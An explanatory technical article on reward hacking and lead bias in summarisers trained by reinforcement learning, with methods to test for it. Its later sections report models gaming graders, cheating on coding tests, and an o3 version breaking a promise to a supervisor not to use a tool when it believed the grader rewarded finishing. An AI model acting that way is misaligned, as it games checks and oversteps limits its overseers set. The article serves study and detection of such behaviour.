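### Two policies in the wrong order

To judge whether the change is good, designers have to compare the total reward with the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for trouble. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

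average reward 1 of π < average reward 1 of π′, and average reward 2 of π > average reward 2 of π′

Suppose that 90% of the newspaper's documents are news stories and 10% are minutes. One policy always copies the first three sentences. The other does the same for news but reports the vote for minutes. The share of questions that readers can answer from the summary stands in for the intended objective:

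| Policy | Total, news | Total, minutes | Average total | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the opening | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.530 | 64% |
| Reports the vote for minutes | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.525 | 71% |

The 64% comes from readers answering 70% of the questions on news and 10% on minutes, and the 71% comes from 70% on news and 80% on minutes. The worse policy has the higher total reward, so the two measures are hackable. The average totals differ by only 0.005 because most documents are news, which the policies treat identically.

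Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Ranking individual summaries correctly isn't enough. Suppose readers can answer 100%, 60% and 0% of the questions from summaries A, B and C, and the total rewards are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Both measures rank A above B above C. But a policy that writes A 70% of the time and C otherwise lets readers answer more questions than one that always writes B (70% against 60%), yet earns a lower total reward (0.38 against 0.40). To prevent such reversals, B's total must lie exactly 60% of the way from C's to A's, at 0.34, and no hand-written bonus will achieve that for every summary.

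Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. If the designer considers only a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable pairs always exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies. That guarantee is much weaker, since training moves through policies not on the list.

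Almost any useful reward is therefore hackable, so hackability alone is no reason to reject a bonus. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to actual hacking. They suggest counting only reversals that lower the true reward by more than some threshold. Designers can take five or six policies that training could plausibly reach, such as lead-3, the starting model and a policy that picks the best of several samples by total reward. For each kind of document, they can then compare the policies' average total rewards with readers' answers. A large reversal is a good reason to change the bonus. Finding none is only weak reassurance, because training may produce a policy that nobody tested.

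Some reversals can be predicted before training. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for a short one, where brevity is as easy to earn as the lead bonus. With one choice of settings, one way of answering is always short but correct only 10% of the time, while another is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. Their average totals are 1.10 and 1.01, so the short answers score higher even though most are wrong. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO then ends up giving only short answers, whatever it starts with. In their experiments, a small language model trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22% of maths problems within four attempts. A version that received credit for brevity only when the answer was correct solved 58%.

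### When the reward model already favours the feature

A learned reward model may already give higher scores to whatever the bonus rewards, in which case adding the bonus counts it twice. Knox and colleagues warn about similar double counting in driving, where separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases such as a preference for length in five reward models. For length, they compared three answers to school maths problems: an incorrect one of about 184 words, a concise correct one of about 171 and a verbose correct one of about 477. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose training was meant to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose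 correct one. A length penalty would offset the oldest model's bias but strengthen the bias of these newer models, so designers have to test the reward model they are using.

Some of the other biases were also large. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The order of the answer options shifted the results by 2% to 28%. All five models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text in the style of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1.

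Fein and colleagues measured position bias in the order of answer options, so they did not test for lead bias. Designers can test for it if the reward model reads the source as well as the summary. They take articles that have a key paragraph in the middle and still make sense when it is moved to the top, then score the same summary of that paragraph against both versions. The average rise in score when the paragraph is at the top is the reward model's own lead bonus. If it is 0.06 and the designers want a total preference of 0.15, they should add only 0.09.

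ROUGE always passes this test because it is calculated without the source article. It can still favour lead sentences if the reference writers relied mainly on the openings of articles. To check for this, designers can ask editors for pairs of equally good summaries, one based on the article's opening and one on later passages, and see whether the main reward scores the ones from the opening higher on average.

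## Testing the trained summariser for lead bias

After training, the designers can test the policy itself. Most start with its average ROUGE score on news, which is almost useless for detecting lead bias. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé trained extractive summarisers on six collections of text for *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, their best system scored 25.6 on ROUGE-2, and the first 100 words of each article scored 24.4. A policy that had learned only to copy the opening would therefore score just 1.2 points below the best system. Much better summaries were possible, since an "oracle" that picks sentences using the reference summary scored 36.2. On transcripts of office meetings, the opening scored 2.0 and the best system 6.1, so a policy that copied the opening would score about two thirds lower than the best system.

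A summariser that copies the opening sentences can also fail badly on news articles. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) give the example of an article about a pizzeria in Indiana that closed after an online threat. Its first three sentences are rhetorical questions, or nearly so, about standing up for your beliefs, and they don't mention the pizzeria. One such article among the 11,490 in the test set has no visible effect on the average score.

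### Plot where the sentences come from

The simplest test needs only the summaries and their source documents. For each sentence in an extractive summary, the tester divides its position in the source by the source's length. For an abstractive summariser, the tester first matches each summary sentence to the source sentence that shares the most word pairs with it. A bar chart then shows what share of the summary sentences comes from each tenth of the source.

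The chart needs a second set of bars for comparison, made from the oracle's sentences or from sentences that editors marked as important. On news, both sets will be tallest at the start. Lead bias is how much taller the summariser's bars are than the comparison bars at the start.

Grenander and colleagues measured lead bias in BanditSum, an extractive summariser trained by reinforcement learning with plain ROUGE as its reward. About 70% of the sentences it chose were among the first three of the article, compared with 27% of those the oracle chose. Kedzie and colleagues found that one of their systems took 58% of its sentences from the first 100 words of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

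A large overlap does not prove that the system relies on position. Kedzie and colleagues found a similar overlap on personal stories from Reddit, where, as the next test shows, their system hardly used position. This is possibly because the stories are short, so the opening makes up a large part of the text.

The chart should also mark where the system's input ends. Ziegler and colleagues cut every article off after 500 tokens, around half of an average CNN article. A chart of positions within the shortened text could show an even spread while leaving out the second half of a typical article.

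### Change the order of the sentences

To test whether the policy relies on position, the tester shuffles the sentences of each document and has the policy summarise it again. The policy is selecting by content if it picks the same sentences as before, and by position if it picks the sentences now at the top. If its selections fit neither pattern, the shuffling may have made the text hard to follow.

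Grenander and colleagues trained and tested BanditSum on several versions of the same news articles. In one version they put a sentence from an unrelated article at the top. These are averages of three ROUGE scores:

| Training text | Original order | Shuffled | Reversed | Unrelated sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lead-3) | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 27.7 |
| Original order | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
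| Shuffled | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Reversed | 21.4 | 26.3 | 33.6 | 21.6 |

The system trained on normal articles lost 7.7 points when the sentences in the test articles were shuffled. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the order of a news story carries information about what matters. But a system trained on shuffled text scored 29.7 on the same shuffled articles, 3.5 points more than the normally trained one, which lost those points by looking for important sentences in the wrong positions.

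Reversing the articles shows the lead bias even more clearly. The normal system scored 33.9 on normal text but only 20.7 on reversed text. A system trained on reversed articles scored 33.6 on reversed text, so the important sentences were about as easy to find at the other end. The normal system therefore had a strong habit of relying on the start of an article, though this test doesn't settle whether that habit amounts to a goal.

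Inserting an unrelated sentence at the top is the cleanest of these tests, because it leaves the rest of the article intact and the sentence doesn't belong in the summary. It lowered lead-3's score by 5.0 points and the normal BanditSum system's by about 2. BanditSum had therefore learned to do more than copy the top of the article, but it still either selected the unrelated sentence or dropped good sentences that the insertion had pushed down.

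A more expensive version shuffles the training documents and leaves the test documents alone. Kedzie and colleagues did this for all six of their collections, with ROUGE-2 as the measure:

| Text | Opening only | Normal training | Shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| News from a 2002 competition | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
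| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

On all three news collections, the system that could not learn from position did worse than copying the opening. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its overlap with the opening fell from 58% to 35%, but it did not find better sentences elsewhere. Position may still be a good guide to news, but this result suggests that the normal system had learned little else. A test that removed every noun from the input also supports this. It lowered a similar system's score by 0.1 points on CNN and Daily Mail articles and by 1.7 on meetings, where the system scored only 5.5 with the nouns included.

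The Reddit and meeting test sets have only 48 and 20 documents, so the small changes there may be due to chance. The drop on medical articles is large, but the opening alone makes a poor summary of them, so the system had probably learned some other pattern of sentence positions. A tester who looked only at the drop would mistake that pattern for lead bias.

Another useful control is a summariser that is given the position of each sentence but none of its words. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) trained one, and it came within 0.7 points of lead-3 on each of three reported scores. If a full summariser mostly agrees with this control, the words of the article are contributing very little to its output.

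### Score early and late documents separately

Shuffled articles are unnatural, so it also helps to test on real articles where the lead makes a poor summary. Grenander and colleagues ranked their test articles by the average position of the best summary sentences. They then scored the 100 articles with the earliest such sentences, the 100 with the latest, and the 100 nearest the median as separate groups.

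They also tried two ways of reducing the bias. One was to train on shuffled articles for two passes through the data and on normal articles for two more. The other was an auxiliary loss, an extra cost during training that pulls the policy's probabilities towards a target:

target for a sentence = ROUGE of that sentence ÷ sum of ROUGE over all sentences

In a four-sentence article with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the targets are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Without this penalty, BanditSum ended training with nearly every sentence rated 0 or 1, so it had stopped exploring. A simpler variant rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities more evenly (higher entropy), but doesn't indicate which sentences should get higher ones.

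| System | Early | Median | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 46.17 | 30.90 | 20.18 |
| BanditSum | 43.10 | 32.65 | 21.63 |
| BanditSum, auxiliary loss | 42.63 | 33.05 | 21.96 |
| BanditSum, entropy variant | 41.96 | 32.59 | 22.12 |
| RNES | 41.76 | 32.11 | 20.62 |
| RNES, shuffled text first | 41.66 | 32.38 | 20.64 |
| Oracle | 50.52 | 47.92 | 42.21 |

BanditSum, a summariser trained by reinforcement learning, scored about 1.6 points above the lead-3 baseline overall. However, it did worse than lead-3 on articles whose best summary sentences appear early. On articles where those sentences appear late, it closed only about 7% of the gap between lead-3 and the oracle.

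The auxiliary loss raised ROUGE by 0.33 points on late articles and lowered it by 0.47 on early ones. Over the whole test set, it produced a statistically significant gain of about 0.15 and cut the share of lead sentences from 70% to 65%. The entropy variant did slightly better on late articles and clearly worse on early ones. With only 100 articles in each group, differences this small could be due to chance, but both methods seem to improve results on late articles at the expense of early ones more than they fix lead bias.

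Training on shuffled text first achieved even less. It left RNES practically unchanged on late articles, and BanditSum's share of lead sentences rose from 69.9% to 70.8%. Two passes through normal articles seem to have been enough to restore the lead bias. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train with a lead bonus and then remove its effects, or to do the two in the reverse order.

A newspaper that runs this test should divide each position by the length of the article. Otherwise the late group will contain more long articles, which may be harder for other reasons. The newspaper should then compare each group's results with and without the bonus. A gain in the early group and a loss in the late group suggests lead bias. If both groups improve, the bonus has probably helped the policy learn something more general.

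### Try other kinds of text

In the fourth test, the tester runs the trained summariser, unchanged, on documents with a different layout (council minutes, feature articles, scientific papers). The tester compares its summaries with the opening of each document and, if possible, with summaries from a system trained on that kind of text.

A poor result could come from lead bias or from the new vocabulary. To separate the two, the tester can move the item with the vote to the top of the minutes and summarise them again. If the vote now appears in the summary, the policy can handle the wording and left the vote out because of its position. If the vote still doesn't appear, unfamiliar wording is the likelier cause.

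A summariser trained on one kind of text can work well on another. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser only on Reddit posts and tried it on news articles. Labellers gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, close to the 5.4 for a similar model trained on news summaries, although the Reddit-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long. A policy trained on text whose opening is a poor summary may rely less on opening sentences, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

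### Ask people who don't know the reward

Most of these tests use ROUGE scores, which don't measure whether a summary is useful. Human readers can judge that if the test is designed carefully. They should see the summary before the article, and should not know which system wrote it or what its reward contained. They can answer questions about the article or list what the summary leaves out. The designers should shuffle the summaries and include unlabelled lead-3 and human-written ones. If readers rate the bonus-trained summaries as highly as the others for news but much lower for meeting minutes, the lead bias is doing harm.

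Language models can be used instead, but they have their own biases. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models acting as judges favoured machine-written summaries over human ones. Larger models also tended to favour the summary shown last, and smaller models the one shown first. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, used GPT-4o to check whether sources supported a summary. Reordering the source documents changed the model's accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points. They recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order has no effect.

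### A lead habit without a lead bonus

Human judges can introduce lead bias as well as detect it. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser had no lead bonus. It learned from a reward model trained on 60,000 human comparisons, with a KL penalty and the fixed −1 for a missing line break. After training, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

On news, 77.6% of the trained summariser's summaries began with the article's first three words, compared with 10.4% for the model before training and 5.1% for human-written references. On Reddit, the trained summariser's figure was 28.3%, compared with 0.6% for references.

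The policy copied the first three words of only 1.4% of news articles that begin with a label such as "Winner:", so it was not choosing text by position alone. Ziegler and colleagues describe such models as "smart copiers". However, the untrained model copied the first three words of only 1.0% of these articles, so the reward may not have taught the policy when to skip an opening.

Copying made the trained policy's summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each collection and found that 29 on news and 26 on Reddit made only supported statements. For a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased much more, the counts were 19 and 8. That model often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Labelers were instructed to penalise statements that were not in the source, and the instructions did not mention copying.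 The starting model was usually wrong when it paraphrased and right when it copied, so a labeler who followed the instructions would reward copying.

That explains why copying beat bad paraphrases, but the labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. On 1,024 news articles, they chose the trained policy over the human references 84% of the time and lead-3 over the references 89% of the time. They also preferred lead-3 to the trained policy, by 60% to 40%. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labelers were taking a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than judging whether it was the right sentence to choose. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers less than half the time.

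The policy then learned to maximise the score from a reward model trained on these choices, so a preference for openings entered through the main reward. A designer who inspected only the hand-written terms would not have found it.

### What Stiennon and colleagues changed

Ziegler and colleagues had collected comparisons continuously while the policy trained, which made poor labeling hard to catch in time. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, who included many of the same researchers, collected them in large batches between training runs. They paid labelers by the hour regardless of output, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, so they could not begin by looking for copied sentences.

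On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Each comparison was a choice between two summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The models were also larger, with up to 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million, and had learned from human-written summaries before reinforcement learning began. To measure copying, Stiennon and colleagues calculated the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the source in the same order. On Reddit, this share fell from 48.9% before reinforcement learning to 46.0% after it for the largest model, but rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one. Training on human comparisons therefore doesn't necessarily increase copying.

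Since these things all changed together, nobody can say which mattered most. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that the starting point was important. When they started from a model that had learned from human summaries, with the same kind of labeling, whole-sentence copying on news was 30% instead of 98%. But accuracy also fell, to 20 out of 30 summaries.

Word-pair overlap also measures copying, not position. A test of the reward model on Reddit posts gives a better clue about position. The larger model scored the human reference above lead-3 (the first three sentences) 56% of the time and above three random sentences 60% of the time, so it gave the opening only a slight advantage over random sentences.

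The better-trained labelers gave lead-3 an average rating of 6.23 and the news references 5.54, partly because lead-3 was about 50% longer. Adjusting for length brought lead-3's rating down to 5.68. The researchers also looked at the 20 cases out of 143 where labelers had preferred lead-3 by at least three points. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were written as highlights on a news site, for people who could see the headline. So the earlier labelers may have been partly right about lead-3, and a preference for the opening is weak evidence of bias if the alternative is a poor summary.

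### Position bias in recent models

Designers today usually start from a general language model, which may have a position bias before they add any reward. Recent measurements of this bias vary considerably by task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied its position. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. The test used 500 questions, so the 2.1-point gap could be mostly chance. Accuracy varied even less with position for models that reason at length before answering.

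Summarising is harder in one respect, because no question tells the model what to look for. The closest match to the council minutes is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates. A separate model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how similar the reconstruction was to the original speech.

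The fitted curve for Claude Sonnet 4 gives a similarity of about 0.46 at the start of a debate, 0.16 two thirds of the way through and 0.22 at the end. For GPT-5, the figures at the same points are 0.50, 0.41 and 0.40. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the end of the debate and often omitted speakers in the middle. A lead bonus would strengthen the bias toward the start in models like Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and might partly offset the bias toward the end in models like Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

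Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the results by theme did. For Claude Sonnet 4, this method raised the similarity two thirds of the way through from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowered it at the opening from 0.46 to 0.38. Wan and colleagues had found that a similar method made summaries less faithful, but they measured whether the source supported the summary's statements. Cunningham and colleagues measured mainly who was represented, which a method can easily improve while making the statements less faithful.

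The effect looks smaller on news. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three articles about abortion, with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries' BERTScore similarity to an article was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when that article came first. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, showed no significant effect, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the difference. The study varied the order of whole articles, so it is only weak evidence about the order of sentences within one.

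*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with different parts of their source documents. Summaries were slightly closer to the beginning than to the middle, but the difference in favour of the beginning was 5% or more in only 4.0% to 7.6% of cases.

Document length probably matters more than these averages suggest. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers were more informative than language models' summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest. This is consistent with models losing material from the middle, although the comparison did not measure position. Lead bias is likely to be mild at most if a newspaper fine-tunes a recent large model for short articles, but serious if it uses a small model on long meeting minutes.

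### Train the same system without the bonus

BanditSum had no lead bonus but still took 70% of its sentences from the lead, and Kedzie and colleagues' systems showed a similar bias without any reward. If a summariser with a bonus also takes 70% from the lead, that figure alone is no evidence that the bonus caused the bias. The bias could have come from the training articles, the references behind ROUGE, the labelers, the input limit or the starting model.

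Only a matched run can separate the bonus from the rest. As in the pilot, the designers compare several runs with the bonus against several at weight zero, with everything else the same. Then they apply the tests for lead bias to both. Here are invented results for the newspaper, as the share of summary sentences that come from the first three sentences of the document:

| | News | Council minutes |
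|---|---|---|
| Editors' own choices | 35% | 5% |
| Starting model | 50% | 30% |
| Trained without the bonus | 62% | 34% |
| Trained with the bonus | 70% | 61% |

On news, the final system exceeds the editors' share by 35 percentage points, but the bonus accounts for only 8 of them. On minutes, the bonus accounts for 27 of 56 points and the starting model for another 25. Removing the bonus would therefore roughly halve the excess on minutes but leave most of it on news.

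## Telling what the trained agent pursues

A matched run shows how much of the lead bias comes from the bonus, but not what the policy has learned. A summariser trained with a lead bonus could have learned to find important content, to take early sentences, or to produce whatever scores well with its grader, the program that calculates the total reward. On an ordinary news story, all three result in the same summary.

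Other cases distinguish between them. The table uses invented main rewards and the newspaper's bonus of 0.05 per lead sentence. The last column compares total rewards.

| Test document | Policy that finds important content | Policy that takes early sentences | Policy that follows the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news story | Opening | Opening | Opening |
| Shuffled news story | Main facts, now in the middle | Whatever is now on top | Main facts (0.40 against 0.35) |
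| Feature on hospital waits | Findings | Anecdote at the top | Anecdote (0.40 against 0.33) |
| News story, bonus moved to the last three sentences | Opening | Opening | Ending (0.43 against 0.40) |

A policy could match the last column on the first three documents without any information about the grader, if it had learned a fixed compromise between content and position, weighted about as they are in the total reward. So only the moved bonus tests whether a policy follows the grader, and that test works only if the policy can detect that the bonus has moved. A program that scores sentences from their words and positions can't detect this, and will keep choosing the opening.

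### The coin at the end of the level

Training can't distinguish between these possibilities if they all earn the same reward on the training documents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

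They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still avoids obstacles competently in the new levels, but it heads for the wrong place.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully. A test on a shuffled news story needs a similar baseline. If 6 of the story's 30 sentences are important, the top three will contain 0.6 of them on average, and a policy that selects purely by position will get credit for those.

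Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also used a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a designer can't safely infer what a policy does from a value estimate trained alongside it.

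Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins elsewhere. Maze agents needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could be. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

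They expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier than the intended goal, because the substitutes depend on simpler features or come up more often. Sentence position fits that description well, because a summariser can read it directly but has to learn from thousands of articles what makes a sentence important.

The comparison with a lead bonus is imperfect, because the reward in CoinRun was correct. The newspaper's reward favours early sentences, so the policy may be doing what its reward specifies. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a badly specified reward from misgeneralisation by the policy's score on the training reward, which is high in the first case and low in the second. Designers can therefore rescore a bad summary with the training reward. The attendance list gets 0.35 and the report of the vote gets 0.30, so the problem is the reward, and the designers should change the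 bonus. If the report of the vote had a main reward of 0.40, a policy that still listed the attendance would be losing reward, and more varied training documents would be the likelier remedy.

### Habits that rise with the reward

A model can learn to follow a feature that predicts the reward imperfectly. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%, then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

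Their explanation is an equation that biologists use for natural selection. Let s be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the trait's average = covariance of ω and s

If 40% of a policy's summaries are lead-style and one step makes each of them 5% more likely, the others have to become about 3% less likely. The covariance is then 0.02, and the lead-style share rises to 42%. The equation is the same whether the reward is for the trait itself or for something else that the trait accompanies. BanditSum may have developed its strong lead bias in the second way, with plain ROUGE as the reward, since early sentences in news tend to score well on ROUGE.

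Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels nearly fixed the CoinRun agent, while hints that were wrong half the time still misled the language model. One likely reason is that the language model's intended behaviour was harder to learn. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, and going to it is hardly more difficult than going right. The language model had to learn arithmetic with half a billion parameters and only 100 training updates, and on a question with four options, a hint that is right half the time is right twice as often as a guess. News summarisation is probably closer to the arithmetic task. When Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences in training articles to remove position as a cue, their systems learned little to replace it, so a newspaper shouldn't expect 2% of unusual articles to stop a summariser from favouring opening sentences.

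### The label at the top of the article

The summariser of Ziegler and colleagues is a useful test case because it didn't choose text simply by its position, although its average behaviour suggests that it did. It usually began its news summaries with the article's first three words, but rarely did so when they included a label such as "Winner:". Among the validation articles, 297 had a colon in their first three words, which usually marks such a label. At its usual rate, the summariser would have copied the opening of about 230 of these articles, but it did so for about four. On Reddit, it copied the opening of only 0.2% of the 3,762 posts that began with a word like "hi" or "okay".

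The model before training skipped labels too, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't establish that their reward model was "smart beyond rewarding copying".

Across all news articles, training raised the rate of copying the first three words from 10.4% to 77.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 30. If the reward model had simply rewarded starting with the first words, the same multiplication would have raised the rate on labelled articles from 1.0% to about 23%. The rate actually rose to only 1.4%, which fits better with a reward for copying in general. The starting model already tended to skip labels, and training made it copy more from the places where it already started. This rough calculation treats all articles as alike, so it can't rule out that the reward model also penalised labels.

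Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this dependence on the starting model, including "rich-get-richer dynamics". Training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces, so behaviour that is common at the start gets more chances to earn reward.

Ziegler and colleagues could have tested their reward model by scoring pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they include the label. Consistently lower scores for the labelled summaries would have shown that the reward model penalised labels. Even then, the policy's ability to omit them might have come from the starting model.

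### Models that follow the grader

Neither the coin example nor the labels example involves a policy that has information about its grader. Large language models do have such information and sometimes use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

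They call this reward-seeking, and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. To do this, they train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader's preference as a fact. The documents never show a model acting on that preference. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

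A single belief isn't enough either. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The researchers therefore train two copies. In one, the grader prefers style f and another party, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

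The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 points for one that always sides with the grader.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

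The researchers also tested the model on a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

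In a separate check, models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also had larger gaps than the original models. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another.

The measure has weaknesses. It identified the right party for most of the models that the researchers had trained to please someone, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. A gap of zero can also mean that the model did not absorb the documents. The o3 result comes from a single training run. Still, the change from 16 points to 78 on the promise test is hard to dismiss, and the gap did not reverse early or late.

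### What a small fixed bonus selects for

OpenAI's run doesn't show that a lead bonus of 0.05 will turn a summariser into a reward-seeker, because it trained a capable model that could already reason about graders. The newspaper's bonus rewards the same thing on every document, so a policy gains nothing by working out what the grader rewards. The habit of taking early sentences gets just as much reward and is far easier to learn.

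*Physics of RL* explores this trade-off in a mathematical toy model. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant with enough diversity, even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

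A summariser could move towards reward-seeking if its designers trained it on many tasks, each with a different bonus. Suppose the prompts state that summaries of news earn a bonus for lead sentences, those of minutes for decisions, and those of reports for figures. The policy would then earn more reward by reading and following the stated rule than by keeping to any fixed habit. This might be exactly what the newspaper wants, as long as the rules are good, but it would also train the policy to look for the rule.

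A fixed bonus doesn't remove reward-seeking that is already there, either. If a newspaper builds its summariser from a general language model, the summariser inherits whatever that model learned in earlier training. The matched run from the previous section helps here too, because the version without the bonus starts from the same model.

### Whether the habit outlives the bonus

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rewarded habit through several generations of ChatGPT's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

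The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage that personality's playful style but unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 launched without it but still used the words more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model shows the rewarded habit, its outputs become training examples, and the habit grows. The company removed the reward,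 filtered the examples for later training, and added an instruction telling GPT-5.5's coding version to avoid the words.

A newspaper could set up the same loop without noticing by training a second summariser on summaries from the first. The second would pick up the lead habit even without a bonus. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found something similar in controlled tests. Models learned shortcuts, such as copying text to score better on automatic metrics. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, and in some cases the normal performance score stayed the same or improved.

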